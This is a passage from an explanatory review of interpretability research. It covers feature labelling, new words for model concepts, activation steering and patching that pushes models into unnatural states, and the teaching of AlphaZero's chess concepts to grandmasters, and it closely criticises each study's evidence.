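The training explicitly rewarded agreement, so the high scores show that the networks' vectors are compatible with a common set of concepts, but not that each network arrived at that set separately. The scores are evidence for shared dimensions in a weak sense, similar to finding a rotation that lines up two spaces.

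Dhimoila and colleagues also checked whether people could see the correspondence. Eight colleagues and relatives did 2,063 trials. In each trial, they saw the set of pictures that most activated a feature in one network, then two sets from another network, one from the feature with the same number and one from a random feature. They chose which of the two looked more like the first set.

| Kind of feature | Correct choices |
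|---|---|
| No training for agreement | 51.7% |
| Trained for agreement, but the benchmark rated the match poor | 58.6% |
| Trained for agreement, and the benchmark rated the match good | 66.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The results follow the order the benchmark predicts, and the differences are statistically reliable, so the benchmark measures something people can see. But the last figure is surprisingly low. If people choose correctly whenever they see a match and guess otherwise, they saw one in only about a third of the trials with supposedly good matches. Results varied far more between features than between participants, so people probably saw some matches easily and others not at all.

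This is a problem for labelling, because a classifier built on the features in that last group was over 90% accurate and remained that accurate when transferred to the other network. Two features can evidently serve the same purpose in a classifier without looking alike to a person. The study also used only the pictures that produced the strongest activity, so it didn't test whether the features agreed on weaker examples.

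### When a label fits only the strongest examples

Researchers who label a feature from its strongest examples are judging it by a tiny and unusual sample. The stable features found by Gerasimov and colleagues were active on 0.44% of words or word fragments, or 4,400 in every million. The 20 strongest examples make up fewer than one in 200 of these. If the label "animal" fitted all 20 but only 40% of the rest, it would be wrong for about 2,600 of the 4,400.

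A label can fail in two ways. The feature may be active for things the label excludes, like the cages that had high values on the "animal" dimension found by Mahner and colleagues. A sample of weaker examples would reveal this. The feature may also be inactive for things the label includes, like the dogs in the example of absorption. A sample of active examples can't reveal this, so the researcher has to collect items that fit the label and check whether they activate the feature.

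A probe has the same weakness, though less obviously. The researcher chooses the label before training the probe, and also chooses the examples that its accuracy depends on.

### New words for model concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that using human words for model features is part of why models are hard to interpret. Its example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI found in a language model in 2017. The unit's activity matched the sentiment of film reviews fairly well, but its name can lead people to assume that it matches the human concept in general. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a separate name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, to remind people that its differences from the human concept are still unknown.

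They also propose teaching a model new words. The researcher adds a word to the model's vocabulary and puts it in prompts such as "give me a ___ answer". Training then adjusts only that word's vector until the model produces the desired kind of answer. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

To capture one of a model's own concepts, Hewitt and colleagues had Google's Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Asking for answers that were "extremely" that word gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". The second request sometimes produced a refusal, and Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. Training the word therefore showed something about what Gemma counts as a good answer, though people could state that finding in ordinary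 English.

Hewitt and colleagues think existing words are not enough, because long descriptions are too clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a definition every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The opposing view is that existing words are enough, because people can combine them to describe an unfamiliar concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may always be possible.

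Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) provide data on this dispute in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. They then asked the model what each word meant and tested its explanations by putting them into the prompt in place of the word. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples each kind of prompt closed.

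| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words have the higher average only because of the row for answers that use "like" a lot. Without that row, the new words average 90% and the long descriptions 92%. A paragraph of ordinary English therefore worked about as well as a specially trained word, while a single ordinary word did much worse. This supports the claims that existing language is sufficient and that it is clumsy.

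However, the experiment didn't test new words where they might help most, because the researchers chose concepts that already have simple English descriptions. A fairer test would use features that no one has managed to describe. The closest they came was a new word for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, would assign a higher probability. With the new word in the prompt, 67% of the answers met this goal, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The researchers didn't compare the word with a long description in that experiment.

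Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, and one suggestion was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity, but people might also give a short answer to such an odd request, so this claim needs to be tested with human participants. If a model does use an ordinary word in its own way, its description of a feature can predict its behaviour well and still mislead the reader.

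A new word for the model's concept avoids suggesting a false match with a human concept, but people would still have to learn the concept's boundaries from examples. If they saw only the strongest examples, they could misunderstand the new word just as they misunderstand "animal". An easier solution is to keep the familiar word, mark it as the model's version, and publish examples that fit the model's concept or the human one, but not both.

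## Experiments that change the model or teach a person

A feature can have an accurate label and still have no effect on what the network does. Suppose one layer represents each prompt by two numbers, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. A positive result leads to a polite reply and a negative one to a blunt reply. Mentioning an animal adds 3 to both numbers. A probe can detect the mention by adding the numbers, but their difference stays the same, so mentioning an animal doesn't affect the reply.

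Removing part of a network, as in the experiment on brain-like attention heads, shows only whether that part matters. To find out how a representation's position in the space affects behaviour, researchers have to move the representation to another position and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

### Steering and state-swapping

Steering usually means adding a vector to a representation while the model runs:

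$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often take $v$ to be the difference between two averages. In the two-number example, suppose that prompts with polite replies average (5, 2) and those with blunt replies average (1, 4), so $v$ is (4, −2). A new prompt at (2, 3) would get a blunt reply because its first number minus its second is −1. Adding half of $v$ moves it to (4, 2), where the difference is 2, and the reply becomes polite. Adding (3, 3), the animal direction, would leave the difference at −1 and the reply blunt.

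State-swapping, also called activation patching, replaces an internal state with one saved from another run. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used it in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* on language models they had trained to track a changing state. One version of their task amounts to turning and flipping a square card. The model reads a list of moves and writes the card's position after each one. Suppose it has just written that the card is a quarter turn clockwise from upright. The researchers leave this text unchanged but replace the model's internal representation of it with the one for three quarters of a turn.

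| Next move | Result from the written position | Result from the swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn clockwise | upside down | upright |
| Quarter turn anticlockwise | upright | upside down |

If the model computes from the swapped state, it should answer "upright" after the first move and "upside down" after the second. An edit that only pushed the model towards one fixed answer couldn't produce both. In this version of the task, the model's next step fitted the swapped state 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. Shih and colleagues mostly edited 16 directions, using differences between average representations, but inserting one saved representation worked just as well. This is strong evidence that the model uses the represented state, though only in models trained to write down every state.

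### Moving along a curve

If a language model uses its circle of weekdays to answer questions, moving its representation around the circle should move its answers through the days in order. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026). They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

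The researchers recorded the model's vector at the end of each question, in layer 28 of 32, and kept the 64 directions in which these vectors varied most. They then averaged the vectors of all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on, and drew a smooth curve through the points using cubic splines. The curve was a closed loop for days and months and had two ends for letters and ages.

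They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For the weekday questions, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. The distance between two outputs $p$ and $q$ was the Hellinger distance,

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,|\sqrt p - \sqrt q|,$$

which is the ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by $\sqrt2$.

To steer the model from Monday to Thursday, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced its vector with each of 50 points in turn along a path between the averages for the two days. They tried both the fitted curve and a straight line. If the days lay on a flat circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line would be only 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day. The midpoint of the curve would be 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and much further from the other days.

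The outputs largely fit this picture. Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single day. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers compared each output $p$ with the closest point $q$ on the curve of natural outputs and added up $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$ over the 50 steps. The total is 0 if every output lies on that curve.

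| Task | Unnaturalness, curved path | Unnaturalness, straight path | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation with output distances, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The straight path's score is nearly three times the curved path's in every row, but the practical difference is larger for ages than for weekdays. Spread over 50 steps, the weekday scores correspond to a typical overlap with natural outputs of 99% for the curved path and 98% for the straight one. For ages, the figures are 90% and 76%. The score doesn't penalise jumps, so an output that switched instantly from a natural "Monday" to a natural "Thursday" would score 0. The smoothness of the transitions is therefore separate evidence, and for weekdays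 it is more impressive than the scores.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and using an optimiser to search for internal vectors that would produce it. The search began from a straight line, but the paths it found were closer in shape to the fitted internal curve. The share of variation explained was 0.47 to 0.78 across the four tasks, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

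The paper uses "shared geometry" to mean this two-way match and the correlations in the table, which show that distances along the internal curve are roughly proportional to distances along the output curve. Both curves belong to the same model. The experiments didn't compare the model's behaviour with people's, and the only human evidence mentioned is a 2015 finding that people who get the day of the week wrong usually name a neighbouring day. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how one model uses its representation, but hardly any about whether people use theirs the same way.

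The result also holds for sequences that the model didn't learn in training. In another experiment, the researchers placed unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" on a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk across it. The model's representations of the words formed a curved sheet, and moving along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted position along one direction of the grid but barely affected the other.

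A further test used a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. Steering the network's internal vector along a straight line produced blurred or misplaced cars, while steering it along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly. The correlation of 0.99 in this test is much less informative, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "output" probabilities from the distances between the internal vector and points on that same curve. The internal and output curves were therefore bound to be closely related.

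The comparison in the language model wasn't quite fair either. On the straight path, the researchers replaced all 4,096 numbers in the vector. On the curved path, they changed only the 64 chosen directions and left the rest of the prompt's own vector in place. Some of the curve's advantage may come from changing less of the vector. Restricting both paths to the same 64 directions would have shown whether it does.

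Independent evidence gives some reason to believe that the curve itself helps. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a model between numerical distributions with different averages but the same spread. Steering along a straight path produced outputs far from any distribution with that spread, while steering along a curved path kept them much closer.

The method needs labelled examples and a known order, so it can't be used for concepts nobody has identified. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to remove both requirements on the same four tasks. They trained a small network to place internal vectors so that the distances between them matched the distances between the model's outputs. Steering with this network reliably produced the intended answer in all four tasks. The intermediate outputs were more natural than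 with the earlier methods for days and months, but less natural for letters and ages. The researcher still has to list the possible answers, which is easy for weekdays but much harder for a concept like dishonesty.

### States the model never reaches by itself

The main objection to all these experiments is that an intervention can put a model into a state that no input would produce. The model's reaction may then reveal little about how it normally works. *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains steering using a related assumption, that a model's abilities decline as stronger steering moves its representations away from their usual region.

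Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily swapping part of one network state into another can produce a state outside the network's natural range. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes lined up with the axes avoid this problem. In language models, they found similar departures from natural states with three common methods: adding a difference between averages, replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping part of a state.

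Curved steering can also produce unnatural activations. Each point on the fitted curve may be natural in its 64 directions, but the researchers combine it with a different prompt's values in the remaining directions, and that combination may never occur.

An unnatural state needn't be a problem. If the change is in a direction that later layers ignore, like the animal direction in the two-number example, the network computes the same result. The worrying case is a change that activates a part of the network that is otherwise silent. Grant and colleagues construct a tiny network in which the natural examples of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One of its hidden units computes

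$$x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$$

and turns negative totals into zero. Its output is zero for all four examples.

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the unit's total 0.5. The unit switches on, and the network now classifies the example as A. The steering worked through a unit that the network never uses on natural examples, but an experimenter would think it had revealed how the network recognises A. Such a change can also have no visible effect in one context and alter the answer in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far the altered states are from natural ones.

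Shih and colleagues found evidence that this matters in practice. They gave language models ten word pairs, such as "dog" with "perro", followed by a new word to translate. In a shuffled version, the Spanish words were paired with the wrong English ones. Steering with a vector built from correct prompts made the model much better at the shuffled version. But in Llama the steering vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's own states for correct and shuffled prompts. In Qwen, on a task that involved changing present-tense verbs to the past tense, it was 77 times as long. The vectors had almost no effect when the researchers shortened them to a natural length.

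Copying in the model's real state from a correct prompt, at the same single layer, also had little effect: less than 2% of the effect of copying in the states at that layer and every later one. This shows that successful steering needn't recreate anything the model does by itself. The natural state could still be important, because later layers can still process the shuffled examples and may overwrite the copied state. Shih and colleagues tested only one task in each model, chosen because steering worked well there.

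Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for a type of swapping in which training first finds the directions that carry a given variable. Ordinarily, this training rewards only the expected change in behaviour. They add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, for ending up far from natural states. If $\hat h$ is the altered state and $h_{CL}$ is a natural state, or an average of several, with the same values of all the variables, the penalty is

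$$\tfrac12\,|\hat h - h_{CL}|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. When Grant and colleagues trained with only a modified penalty on an artificial task, the gap between altered and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the swaps still had the intended effect more than 99% of the time. The directions found this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

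Keeping altered states closer to natural ones lowers the risk of activating a silent part of the network but doesn't remove it, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. Using averages adds another problem. In their tiny network, the average of the two A examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all the hidden units are off, so the network doesn't classify it as A. A penalty that pulled altered states towards this average would pull them towards a state that is neither natural nor effective. A natural example is a safer target where one exists.

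### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can't swap people's internal states, but they can teach people new concepts. If a network has a concept that people lack, researchers can look for examples of it, show people the examples and test whether their behaviour changes.

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, suits this experiment because it learned only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts could still be predicted accurately from its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

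The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero's search gave each position a preferred line of play and several worse ones. They looked for a vector, with as few non-zero entries as possible, whose dot product with the network's state was higher along the preferred line than along the worse ones. Each such vector was a candidate concept, and other positions in which it separated good lines from bad ones served as examples of it.

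Most candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them by trying to teach each one to an early version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's examples, trained it on some of those examples and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

A second filter tested novelty. The researchers found the main directions in which the network's states vary across AlphaZero's games, and did the same for games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than those from the human games, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

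Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on three or four concepts each, with different concepts for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
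|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, the weakness justified giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players know each of these ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples of this concept have in common.

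All four players improved, but the statistical evidence is weaker than reported. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but calculated in the usual way, it would be at least about 0.32 for any whole-number changes that fit these counts. On that calculation, the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about 11% of the time.

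Without a control group, even a reliable gain wouldn't show that the players had learned these particular concepts. After seeing a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, they may have learned only to look for quiet or odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for unobvious ideas. But these players found only a quarter of the moves in the first test, so a general hint could have helped a lot. The new puzzles may also have been easier, since random assignment can't ensure equal difficulty with only four puzzles per concept.

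The experiment with the student network did have a control, in which the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on a concept's examples helped more than this, but it also helped more when the student was tested on random positions. So even in this experiment, some of the benefit wasn't specific to the concept.

It is also unclear whether people lacked the concepts to begin with. The novelty filter only compares games, and a player can understand an idea that rarely arises in human games. Three of the four grandmasters found some of AlphaZero's moves before any teaching.

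The study is reasonable evidence that top players can learn to agree with AlphaZero more often in positions they would otherwise misjudge. It is only suggestive evidence that they acquired new concepts, and it doesn't test whether a player's version of a concept covers the same positions as AlphaZero's. A better design could use the same number of world champions, with each player studying half of the concepts and taking the final test on all of them, so that the untaught half served as a control. The players could also sort new positions into those that fit a concept and those that only look similar, which would show where they draw its boundary.
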